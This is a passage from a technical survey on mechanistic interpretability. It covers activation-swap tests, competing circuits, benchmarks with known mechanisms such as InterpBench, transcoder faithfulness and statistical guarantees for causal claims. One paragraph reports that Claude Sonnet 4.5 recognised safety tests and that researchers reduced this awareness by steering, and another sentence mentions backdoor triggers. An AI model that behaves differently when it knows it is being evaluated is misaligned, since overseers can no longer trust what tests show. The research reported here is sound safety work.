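Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the correct one. Replacing 12 random units never had this effect.

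The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had 4 units in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no unit in common were each enough to change the preferred answer.

The pattern of effects suggests that rival explanations are a less severe problem here than they appear. Adding up the effects of single units predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.84 and 0.90. If each unit contributes a little to a total, any subset that pushes the total past a threshold will change the answer, and two such subsets are parts of the same sum rather than separate mechanisms.

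Differences in the model's confidence fit this reading. Yavuz measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the correct and intermediate answers, and a smaller gap takes less to overcome. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a gap below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory.

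The groups also did more than carry the intermediate answer. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question considerably weakened the correct answer, so part of the effect was disruption, and a subset can change the answer to Simba without representing Simba.

### Different subnetworks, one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether different subnetworks do different things. In their copying task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C again, and the model should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set with a natural mixture. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 subnetworks.

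The subnetworks for different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. A researcher comparing wiring diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different methods. Three results point the other way:

- Connections that the search found for only one band also improved performance on the others.
- In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the subnetworks' performance.
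- Swapping internal activations between bands left the copying intact.

Repeated searches within the same band also returned different connections, so the words can't be the only cause of the variation. Makou and colleagues think that ACDC keeps some redundant routes and drops others, and that small differences in the data determine which. In the earlier OR gate example, the order of the search similarly determined which input ACDC kept.

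A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and ignoring the prompt in favour of a memorised answer when given another. They had already confirmed, by removing components, that the two rules relied on different parts in six of these models. The tests that gave the negative result did find the difference in those models.

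The tests could reliably detect an advantage for a subnetwork's own frequency band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also compared connections between whole components, so two bands could still use different features inside a component.

Some evaluations of a subnetwork keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Very different subnetworks can all look faithful when so many rejected connections are restored.

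*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result for subnetworks that differ because of defensible choices in the analysis: they couldn't functionally replace one another. Both findings can be right because they concern different sources of variation. Together they show that neither different wiring nor a shared task is enough to establish whether two subnetworks use the same mechanism.

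### When are two interpretations the same?

The comparisons so far have started with explanations already written down. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They take the results of Méloux and colleagues to mean that algorithms and subnetworks stand in a many-to-many relation, so comparing one algorithm with one subnetwork shows little. They propose comparing whole families of implementations, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

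Nobody can examine every possible implementation, so they estimate the answer with a score called congruity:

1. Take two networks. Make a variant of each by changing parts that don't matter to the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm as it was.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.
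4. Repeat this n times and count the comparisons, s, in which a network is at least as close to its own variant. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round makes two comparisons, so if a network's own variant always wins, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If it wins only half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1, because the activations don't distinguish the two families.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 network variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores when compared with one another. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01. The score therefore showed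 degrees of similarity, which a yes-or-no verdict would not.

They then used sentences in which the model has to name the right person, like the ones about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the score between them was 0.13. If a 160-million-parameter model and a 2.8-billion-parameter model share an interpretation, researchers could study the smaller one and apply the result to the larger.

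The method only partly avoids the problem of non-uniqueness. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing components that earlier studies had placed outside the relevant subnetwork. If those studies had picked one of several sufficient subnetworks, some of the changed components might have been part of another. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm. The definition still depends on which alignments are allowed, since with unrestricted maps almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

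### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and several explanations can do that equally well. The blog post *paper spotlight is interpreting neural networks mathematically well defined* (2025) similarly presents the XOR result as explanatory pluralism, in which several valid explanations coexist, each describing a different abstraction of the same computation.

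This is clearly right for explanations that differ only in names or detail. For example, we don't need to decide whether a variable stands for XOR or its negation. It is also reasonable for explanations that differ in location, if they claim only that certain units are sufficient.

The pragmatic view is harder to defend when the explanations would lead people to act differently. In the network with y = max(y1, y2), someone who accepted the XOR-first circuit as the whole mechanism might try to disable the behaviour by holding h1 and h2 at 0. This would fail because the other half of the network would still produce the right answers, even though the XOR-first explanation predicts every ordinary output correctly. For control, the explanations therefore need to agree about the effects of the interventions people plan to make, and passing the same other tests doesn't guarantee that.

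Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position but doesn't reject this view. It argues that realists can claim to have found the algorithm only if the evidence singles it out, a condition called identifiability. If several algorithms fit the evidence, the honest result is to report all of them.

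Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for anyone who thinks that understanding requires a unique explanation. They also point to the "inner interpretability" framework, which validates an explanation against several criteria instead of one. The cancelling network shows why that could help. Its two circuits tie on all 64 swaps of their own units, but swapping one unit that a circuit leaves out is enough to break that circuit.

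## Do the tests give the right answer when the mechanism is known?

We can trust a test of mechanism only if it accepts true explanations and rejects false ones. To check this, we need networks whose mechanism we already know. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of search methods relied mostly on subnetworks that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. We can instead build a known mechanism into a network, either by setting its weights directly or by training it to implement a chosen circuit.

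### Setting the weights

We know the gates in the example network and the handcrafted equality network because someone chose the weights to produce them. A tool called Tracr automates this for transformers. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language for computations that transformers can perform, and compiles it into weights that implement the program.

Tracr's networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in the same units. A search method could do well on them simply because almost everything irrelevant is inactive.

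### Training a network to obey a circuit

Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, uses activation swaps as training examples. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network fixed and adjusts the alignment, whereas IIT keeps the alignment fixed and adjusts the network:

1. Choose a circuit and decide which units should carry each variable.
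2. Make a swap in the network and the matching swap in the circuit.
3. Treat the circuit's answer as correct, and change the network's weights slightly to bring its output closer to that answer.

The quantity to minimise is the total error over all pairs of a base b and a source s:

L_IIT = Σ Loss(Circ(b, X ← s), Net(b, G ← s))

The notation is the same as for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), except that Net now stands for the raw output, before any threshold. Loss is a standard measure of the error between the two answers.

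Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes p AND q using two hidden units and no ReLU:

- u1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- u2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
- o = u1 + u2 − 1, which counts as 1 when it is above 0

On (1,1), o is 0.5 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, and on the other three inputs it is at most −0.45. The network therefore gives the right answer on all four inputs.

The circuit stores p in one variable and q in another, so we align u1 with p and u2 with q. Suppose the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,0). Copying p from the source makes the circuit return 1 AND 1 = 1. But copying u1 from the source makes the network's output 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as 0. The output exceeds the threshold only when each unit receives an extra 0.05 from the other unit's input, which happens only when both activations come from (1,1).

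There are 16 swaps for each unit, and 6 of the 32 fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. A single training update on the failed swap is enough to correct all six:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.45p + 0.05q | 0.5012p + 0.05q |
| u2 | 0.05p + 0.5q | 0.05p + 0.5512q |
| o | u1 + u2 − 1 | 1.0231·u1 + 1.0256·u2 − 0.9488 |
| o after the swap above | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| IIA | 81.25% | 100% |

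Each unit still depends slightly on the other unit's input, but no longer enough to change an answer. The loss is still above zero because the raw outputs don't exactly equal the circuit's answers. Zero loss guarantees a perfect IIA but isn't necessary for one.

Geiger and colleagues wanted to build better networks rather than test cases. In one of their tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. On this task and two language tasks, IIT gave better results than training on extra examples or extra objectives derived from the same circuit.

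### Silencing everything outside the circuit

IIT swaps only the aligned units, so the others can still influence the output, as in the earlier counterexample with two equal units. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed strict IIT, which adds a second error term:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, Net(b, U ← s))

Here U is a component outside the alignment, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping U adds to the loss if it moves the output away from y_b. A third term measures the network's errors without any intervention.

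*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers built with this method. Tracr programs supply the circuits for 85 of them, and the other uses a simplified circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The new transformers have more attention heads than the Tracr originals, so some heads have no role in the circuit. The 16 main models were trained until every aligned swap in the validation data gave the circuit's answer and every swap outside the circuit left the output unchanged.

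Ordinary IIT left several components outside the circuit with large effects on the output. After strict training, most of them had no effect in the final evaluation, and the most influential one changed 9% of outputs. Sun and Toneva used the same training to produce transformers of very different sizes, with two to six layers, that all implement the same known algorithm.

The mechanism in these models is less certain than in a network with handwritten weights, because the evidence for it comes from swaps. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead, the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of answers in one model. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable. Replacing all the components outside the circuit at once greatly reduced accuracy in some models, especially those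 that output a number rather than a category.

*InterpBench* is therefore better suited to testing search methods than to testing swaps, because its models were trained until the true circuit scored well under swaps.

### Can search methods find the known circuit?

Search methods rank a network's connections by how much they seem to matter. A common way to score a ranking is to measure how often a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

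Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tests connections one by one, did best, but they found no statistically significant difference between it and EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of swaps from gradients at several points between two inputs. Earlier studies that used hand-analysed subnetworks hadn't shown whether ACDC was better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. On these models, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

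Plain EAP, which uses a cruder gradient estimate, performed poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap passed. The poor result may therefore be a side effect of how they built the models.

*MIB* reports a different ranking on an *InterpBench* model. Versions of plain EAP scored 0.73 to 0.78, close to the best score of 0.81, while a random ranking scored 0.44. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by swapping it, scored 0.28. The researchers ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also suggest that testing connections separately can poorly predict the effect of changing several together.

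The methods more often miss connections that belong in the subnetwork than include unnecessary ones. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), missed connections account for 72% to 81% of the errors that three methods make on the 16 models.

A better search wouldn't help if the score used to compare candidates preferred the wrong one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on ten *InterpBench* models:

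1. They started from the known circuit and exchanged some of its connections for others, so every candidate had the same size.
2. They scored each candidate by replacing all signals outside it and comparing its output probabilities with the full model's.
3. On new prompts, they checked how often each candidate gave the same answer as the full model.

A pair counted as misranked if the score ranked the candidate that agreed less often with the full model higher. The score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of candidate pairs, depending on the model, when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and between 8.4% and 70.2% when the replacements were zeros. In one model, using zeros made the score rank an altered subnetwork above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, and those altered subnetworks agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average.

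Some of the gap between using zeros and using other prompts as the source of replacements comes from the design, because step 3 always took its replacements from other prompts. But this can't explain the misrankings in the first set, where both measurements used the same kind of replacement.

Finding the right components does not show what each one computes. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language model agents 84 known circuits from *InterpBench* and asked them to explain the circuits' 163 components. The agents could inspect activations, propose a role for a component and test it with interventions. The best agent chose the right role from five categories for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The agents' written descriptions were weaker,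 with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with a reasonable hypothesis, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run or hypotheses they never resolved.

### Right outputs from the wrong computation

Some researchers replace part of a network with a simpler model and study the replacement. A transcoder, for example, predicts a layer's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Studying the transcoder can reveal the layer's mechanism only if both compute the output in the same way.

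Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, tested this at Anthropic on a layer with a known mechanism. The layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

This is the same kind of pair as h1 and h2 in the example network.

When the training data were random lists, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that is active on p and produces the whole answer at once:

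p · ReLU(λ·(x1 + x2 + x3) − β)

where λ and β are constants. The original layer has no special treatment for p. The transcoder learned one because its training rewards using few features, and on p this feature does the work of three.

With λ = 1 and β = 2, the memorised feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places on p, because the first three numbers add up to 3. If the first number is reduced to 0.9, the true layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1, but the memorised feature by itself returns 0.9 in all three places, because it depends only on the sum.

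Olah proposes to fix this by comparing Jacobians as well as outputs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each output of the true layer depends only on the corresponding input, but the memorised feature makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising this difference during training removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

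This amounts to testing small interventions on the input, which can expose a difference that doesn't show up in the outputs on the training data. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and warns that a transcoder could reduce the penalty artificially by using barely active features with large weights.

Later studies suggest the concern isn't limited to this example. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared Jacobians for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 language models. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of the layer's own hidden units, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the real layer.

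*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a network with known features. Its transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the directions it learned had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, where 1 means identical. A sparse autoencoder, which reproduces activations instead of a layer's computation, did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

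### Locating variables in language models

*MIB* tests methods on language models that nobody trained to follow a particular circuit. In one part of the benchmark, the researchers propose a causal model of a task, and each method has to find where the language model stores one of the causal model's variables. For most tasks, the score is IIA.

One proposed variable is the carry in two-digit addition. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, while 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. If we copy the carry from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

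The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in the best layer for each variable. The first two variables come from multiple-choice questions, and the third from questions about cities.

| What the method swaps | Answer letter | Position of the answer | City's country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 100% | 91% | 64% | 65% |
| Selected units | 100% | 73% | 59% | 58% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 99% | 65% | 57% | 55% |
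| All activations at the location | 100% | 68% | 53% | 45% |

DAS was usually the best method across the benchmark, as expected, since it is the only one that learns its directions from the causal model's predictions. Sparse autoencoder features generally did no better than ordinary units. For the answer letter, swapping everything also scored 100%, so a perfect score on that variable doesn't distinguish a precise method from a crude one.

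Results for the carry variable were at chance in Gemma-2 and showed only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form that these methods can't find. If the models had been built with a carry variable, low scores would clearly be a failure of the method, but here the proposed circuit could be wrong instead.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from a community competition. One team extended DAS with nonlinear steps. On Llama-3.1, the simpler version of this method raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, but the best score for the carry stayed at 65%. A more flexible version did about equally well on the city questions. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods can find variables the model doesn't have, as Sutter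 and colleagues showed, so the higher scores need further checks.

### From built-in mechanisms to learned ones

The *InterpBench* models are very small, and each performs one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that they are still a worst-case check, because a method that fails on them won't work on the largest language models. That may be too strong. Plain EAP did poorly on their benchmark, perhaps because the gradients were unusually small, but in *MIB* it was among the better methods for finding subnetworks that reproduce GPT-2's behaviour.

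Success on networks with known mechanisms is even harder to generalize to ordinarily trained networks. *InterpBench* models resemble ordinary networks in the distribution of their weights, and they are closer to them than Tracr's networks are in how ACDC behaves. But strict training also gives each variable its own component and stops the other components from affecting the output, and nothing in ordinary training encourages either.

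GPT-2 Small has no such clear boundary between its published subnetwork and the rest of the model. When Gupta and colleagues measured its components on the sentences about names, some attention heads outside the subnetwork had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer, which is also outside the subnetwork, changed 99.9% of answers. A method that can separate components with an effect from those with none may still fail when most components have some effect.

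Khan and colleagues also tried their agents on a subnetwork for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, which had learned the task in ordinary training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, judged by agreement with an earlier published analysis. That analysis could itself be mistaken, and Claude could have seen it in training.

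## What evidence is enough to accept a claimed mechanism?

Two incompatible circuits can each pass every swap test on the same network, and a flexible enough map between circuit and network can get a perfect score even when the network can't do the task. No single score is therefore enough to establish a mechanism. Each of the seven criteria below guards against a different error. A modest claim needs to meet only some of them, but a claim to show how the network computes its answer must meet all seven.

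### Seven criteria

Researchers who claim a mechanism should state which inputs the claim covers, which units a tester may change, and what values the tester may give them. Otherwise, defenders of the claim can dismiss any failed test as irrelevant. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers should name the exact quantity they want to measure and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence.

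Whether a claimed mechanism passes a test can depend on the choice of interventions. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier, keeping those whose activations varied most, and then made the same swaps in the smaller network and the original. The two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

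The interventions should also cover different low-level states that give a variable the same value. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires, as a precondition, that low-level states with the same high-level label have the same effect.

**2. The results need a separate score for the swaps that should change the output.** Otherwise a unit with no effect can get a high overall score, as h4 did with 75%.

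**3. The result needs to be compared with claims that should fail.** An inert unit gives the baseline. A rival circuit shows whether the test can distinguish between two explanations, and an untrained network shows how much of the score the method can produce by itself.

Other scores need baselines too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a group's necessity as the share of performance that disappears when we replace the group's activations, and its sufficiency as the share that remains when we replace everything else. We can work these out for the example network, using accuracy as the measure of performance and taking replacements from one random input:

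| Group | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2} | 25% | 75% |
| h4, the unit with an outgoing weight of 0 | 0% | 62.5% |

The XOR gate looks barely necessary and the inert unit looks mostly sufficient, because the right answer is 0 on six of the eight inputs. The survey therefore recommends comparing each group with random groups of the same size.

Different kinds of evidence need different comparisons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether three models used an internal representation of a cue that changed their decisions. The researchers scored each component's contribution, copied whole components between runs, and recovered the cue's identity from activations. Every result that looked like a success failed its control. In the model with the largest effect, a scrambled direction reproduced most of that effect. A later test passed, but only on one measure in one model,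 and the interventions it compared differed in size.

Researchers should fix or restrict the map before testing, so that it doesn't supply a computation that the network doesn't perform. If they have to learn the map, they should limit its form in advance, train it on one set of swaps and report its score on another.

**5. The evidence should account for the units left out.** A group of units can be enough to produce a behaviour without being the whole mechanism. Joshi and colleagues point out that anyone who calls a group "the" mechanism is also claiming that the network needs it and has no alternative.

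A high recovery score can't show whether the attention heads left out of a claimed mechanism matter. Asiaee had GPT-2 Small complete the sentences about Mary and John. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that came back when Asiaee restored certain heads. Restoring 13 heads gave 97.2%, but restoring only three gave 96.4%, so either group looks nearly complete by itself.

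**6. The claim should survive changes that leave the network's function the same.** A result that depends on the order or scale of the hidden units describes how the network is written down rather than its mechanism. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) requires invariance under such changes for any measure of whether two networks share a mechanism.

Retraining from a new random starting point is a different test, because it produces a different network. If the same circuit appears in other units, the result is consistent with the claim about the algorithm but not with the claim about which units implement it.

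An explanation should be tested on new inputs, because it may fit only the examples researchers used to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. These inputs should differ from the original examples in ways that matter to the claim. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* describes a backdoor, a hidden response to a special trigger, that existing similarity measures missed when they had only inputs without the trigger.

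### When nobody can run every swap

The example network has only 64 swaps of a single group, so we can compute the score exactly. For larger networks, researchers have to test a sample of swaps, which can miss rare failures. For example, the finer circuit with an OR gate fails 2 of the 64 swaps of h1. Twenty swaps drawn at random, with repeats allowed, would miss both failures 53% of the time.

The simplest guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws them independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score is then within

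√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true score. For 5,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.019, so a measured score of 95% means a true score between about 93.1% and 96.9%.

The guarantee fails if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good. Each look is another chance to catch the score at a lucky moment. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* solves this by dividing the permitted error among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after n swaps is

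δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The new margin is

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true score is within this margin at every n, so the researcher can stop at any time. After 5,000 swaps, δₙ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the margin is 0.046, about 2.4 times as wide as before.

Asiaee also uses a tighter method based on betting. To test the hypothesis that the circuit is wrong on 10% of swaps, we start with a capital of 1 and bet against the hypothesis on each swap. At the largest stake Asiaee allows, each correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.05. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. After 62 correct predictions in a row, the capital passes 20 and we can reject the hypothesis. Asiaee's method starts with smaller bets, so it takes 64.

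The table compares how many swaps a circuit must pass, with no failures, to support a true score of at least 90% at δ = 0.05.

| Method | Can the researcher stop at any time? | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, n fixed in advance | No | 185 |
| Hoeffding, error divided among stopping points | Yes | 889 |
| Betting | Yes | 64 |

Researchers often want to test mostly the swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this if they weight the results to compensate. A swap made five times as likely to be tested counts for a fifth as much, so the average still applies to the original mixture of swaps.

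Choosing the best of many candidates requires another correction, because the winner may have scored highest by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 5,000 swaps fixed in advance, this increases the margin only from 0.019 to 0.033.

None of this shows that the circuit is right. In the network with cancelling terms, both rival circuits would receive the same certificate, because each passes every test that swaps its own units. Asiaee accepts this limit and distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the score identifies the mechanism.

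### Do papers state their assumptions?

An identification assumption is a condition that must be true for a result to support a causal claim. For an activation swap, one such assumption is that the swap doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state these assumptions.

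In an initial review, one coder assessed ten selected papers on subnetworks, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section listing its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied wholly or partly on a good test score instead of stating the assumptions. The other two, including the study of dormant pathways by Makelov and colleagues, examined how such scores can mislead.

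In a second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no sections dedicated to assumptions, and found that 19 to 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. An abstract can't show whether a paper has such a section, so this audit adds little evidence that the sections are missing. The first audit searched the main texts, but its ten hand-picked papers can't establish how common the problem is.

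Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, work out what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

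The fourth requirement is the most useful, because listing assumptions doesn't show that they are true. Researchers who use a learned rotation, for example, could state that the search found a real alignment and not an accident of training, but they would still need something like an untrained network to test that.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. For example, "encodes" can suggest that a network uses some information when a probe has shown only that the information is present. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't treat it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

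### Lessons from neuroscience

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on a field that has struggled with the same problem for decades. They begin with the warning that every inference depends on how researchers make their measurements, then propose five principles:

1. **Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis.** In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that responded to it individually.
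2. **Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.** Many parts of the human visual system contain information about an object's category, but only some of them predict how people categorise it.
3. **Separate causal relevance from causal role.** Suddenly silencing a song area in a zebra finch disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers. The sudden change also disturbs areas further downstream, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced area does.
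4. **Separate the roles of components from their organisation.** When researchers briefly silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the planning period ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and help restore the other.
5. **Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the first choice.** Language models can keep the same algorithm during training while the components that carry it change.

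In the example network, h1 is causally relevant but is only half of the XOR gate. Once we learn this, we return to the first principle and choose the pair instead of h1 alone.

Researchers can use these five principles to decide what to ask next, but the principles don't specify how strong the evidence for an answer must be. A study that follows all five may still need baselines and error margins.

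### The pragmatic objection

Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that complete understanding is the wrong goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now looks for methods that succeed on measurable tasks connected to AI safety. In Anthropic's safety tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when it was being tested, and researchers weakened this awareness by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that they didn't fully explain the mechanism but could then assess how the model behaved when it was less aware of the test.

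Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed at the task but fail in the cases that matter. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which stopped working well when the data changed.

The two sides disagree mainly about what follows from the experiment. "Subtracting this direction reduces test awareness on these prompts" is a causal claim, but it doesn't describe a circuit. Supporting it requires a stated domain, good comparisons and fresh prompts, but not an account of every other component.

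Hu and colleagues would say that the result establishes causal relevance but not a role. That is a practical problem when people rely on the intervention in conditions they can't test, such as a future model, because they need some reason to expect the same effect. Knowing the mechanism could give them one.

### Claims that hold for some inputs

A circuit may describe a network well on some inputs and badly on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, deal with this by assigning different circuits to different inputs:

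1. For each circuit, test swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. Find a large set of inputs on which one circuit reaches a chosen interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and assign those inputs to it.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs and circuits.
4. Give any leftover inputs to a trivial circuit, which goes straight from input to output and makes no claim about the steps between.

They measure a claim's strength by its coverage, the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial circuit. Requiring higher accuracy usually reduces coverage. Sending every input to the trivial circuit gives perfect accuracy but explains nothing.

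The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small after training it to evaluate Boolean expressions such as NOT((NOT X) AND Y). The model answered all 64 possible inputs correctly. It could have evaluated the expression from the inside out, or first applied the outer NOT to each part, which turns this example into X OR (NOT Y). Each candidate circuit stored one intermediate value from one of these methods, and the researchers looked for that value in layer 10 of 12.

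| Claim about layer 10 | Required IIA | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit | 100% | 50% or less |
| One circuit for X and another for X after its own operator | 100% | 75% |
| Best reported pair of circuits | 100% | 88% |
| One circuit | 80% | 100% |

The same layer therefore supports a perfect account of at most half the inputs or a rough account of all of them. Combining circuits improves this trade-off between accuracy and coverage. However, the procedure chooses the inputs after seeing which swaps pass, so perfect accuracy on them isn't independent evidence for the account. It also lists those inputs without explaining why the network would treat them differently.

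Another problem is that each circuit is tested only on swaps within its own set. In the example network, suppose we align X with h1 when a is at least b, and with h2 on the two remaining inputs. In the first set, h2 is always 0 and h1 equals a XOR b. In the second, a XOR b is always 1. The combined claim therefore has 100% coverage and 100% accuracy, although h1 alone passes only 81% of all swaps.

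This makes a single gate that is spread over two units look like two separate mechanisms. The combined claim leaves out the 24 swaps between the two sets, and 12 of those fail. For GPT-2, coverage of 88% means 56 inputs. If two circuits each covered half of them, swaps within the two halves would together make up only 37.5% of all ordered pairs of different inputs.

### The verdict on h1 and h2

We can now apply the seven criteria to the claim that {h1, h2} is an XOR gate.

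| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stated domain | a, b and c are 0 or 1; the pair may take the values (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1) |
| Swaps that should change the output | All pass, and so do the others |
| Comparisons | An inert unit fails all the swaps that should change the output, h1 alone fails half of them, and the AND-first circuit doesn't fit this layer |
| Map | It uses whole units, with values taken from ordinary runs |
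| Units left out | Only h3, which carries c |
| Stability | Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change the results |
| Fresh cases | None remain, because the tests cover the whole domain |

An untrained network would add nothing here, since nobody trained a map. There is no sampling error either, because we can run every swap.

To account for h3, we can give the circuit a separate variable for its copy of c. If we take the pair from one source and h3 from another, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of a base and two sources. These produce only six patterns of hidden activations, all of which also occur in ordinary runs. The circuit predicts the output for each pattern.

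If we multiply h1 by 10, the value map must send (10,0) rather than (1,0) to 1, but every swap gives the same answer as before.

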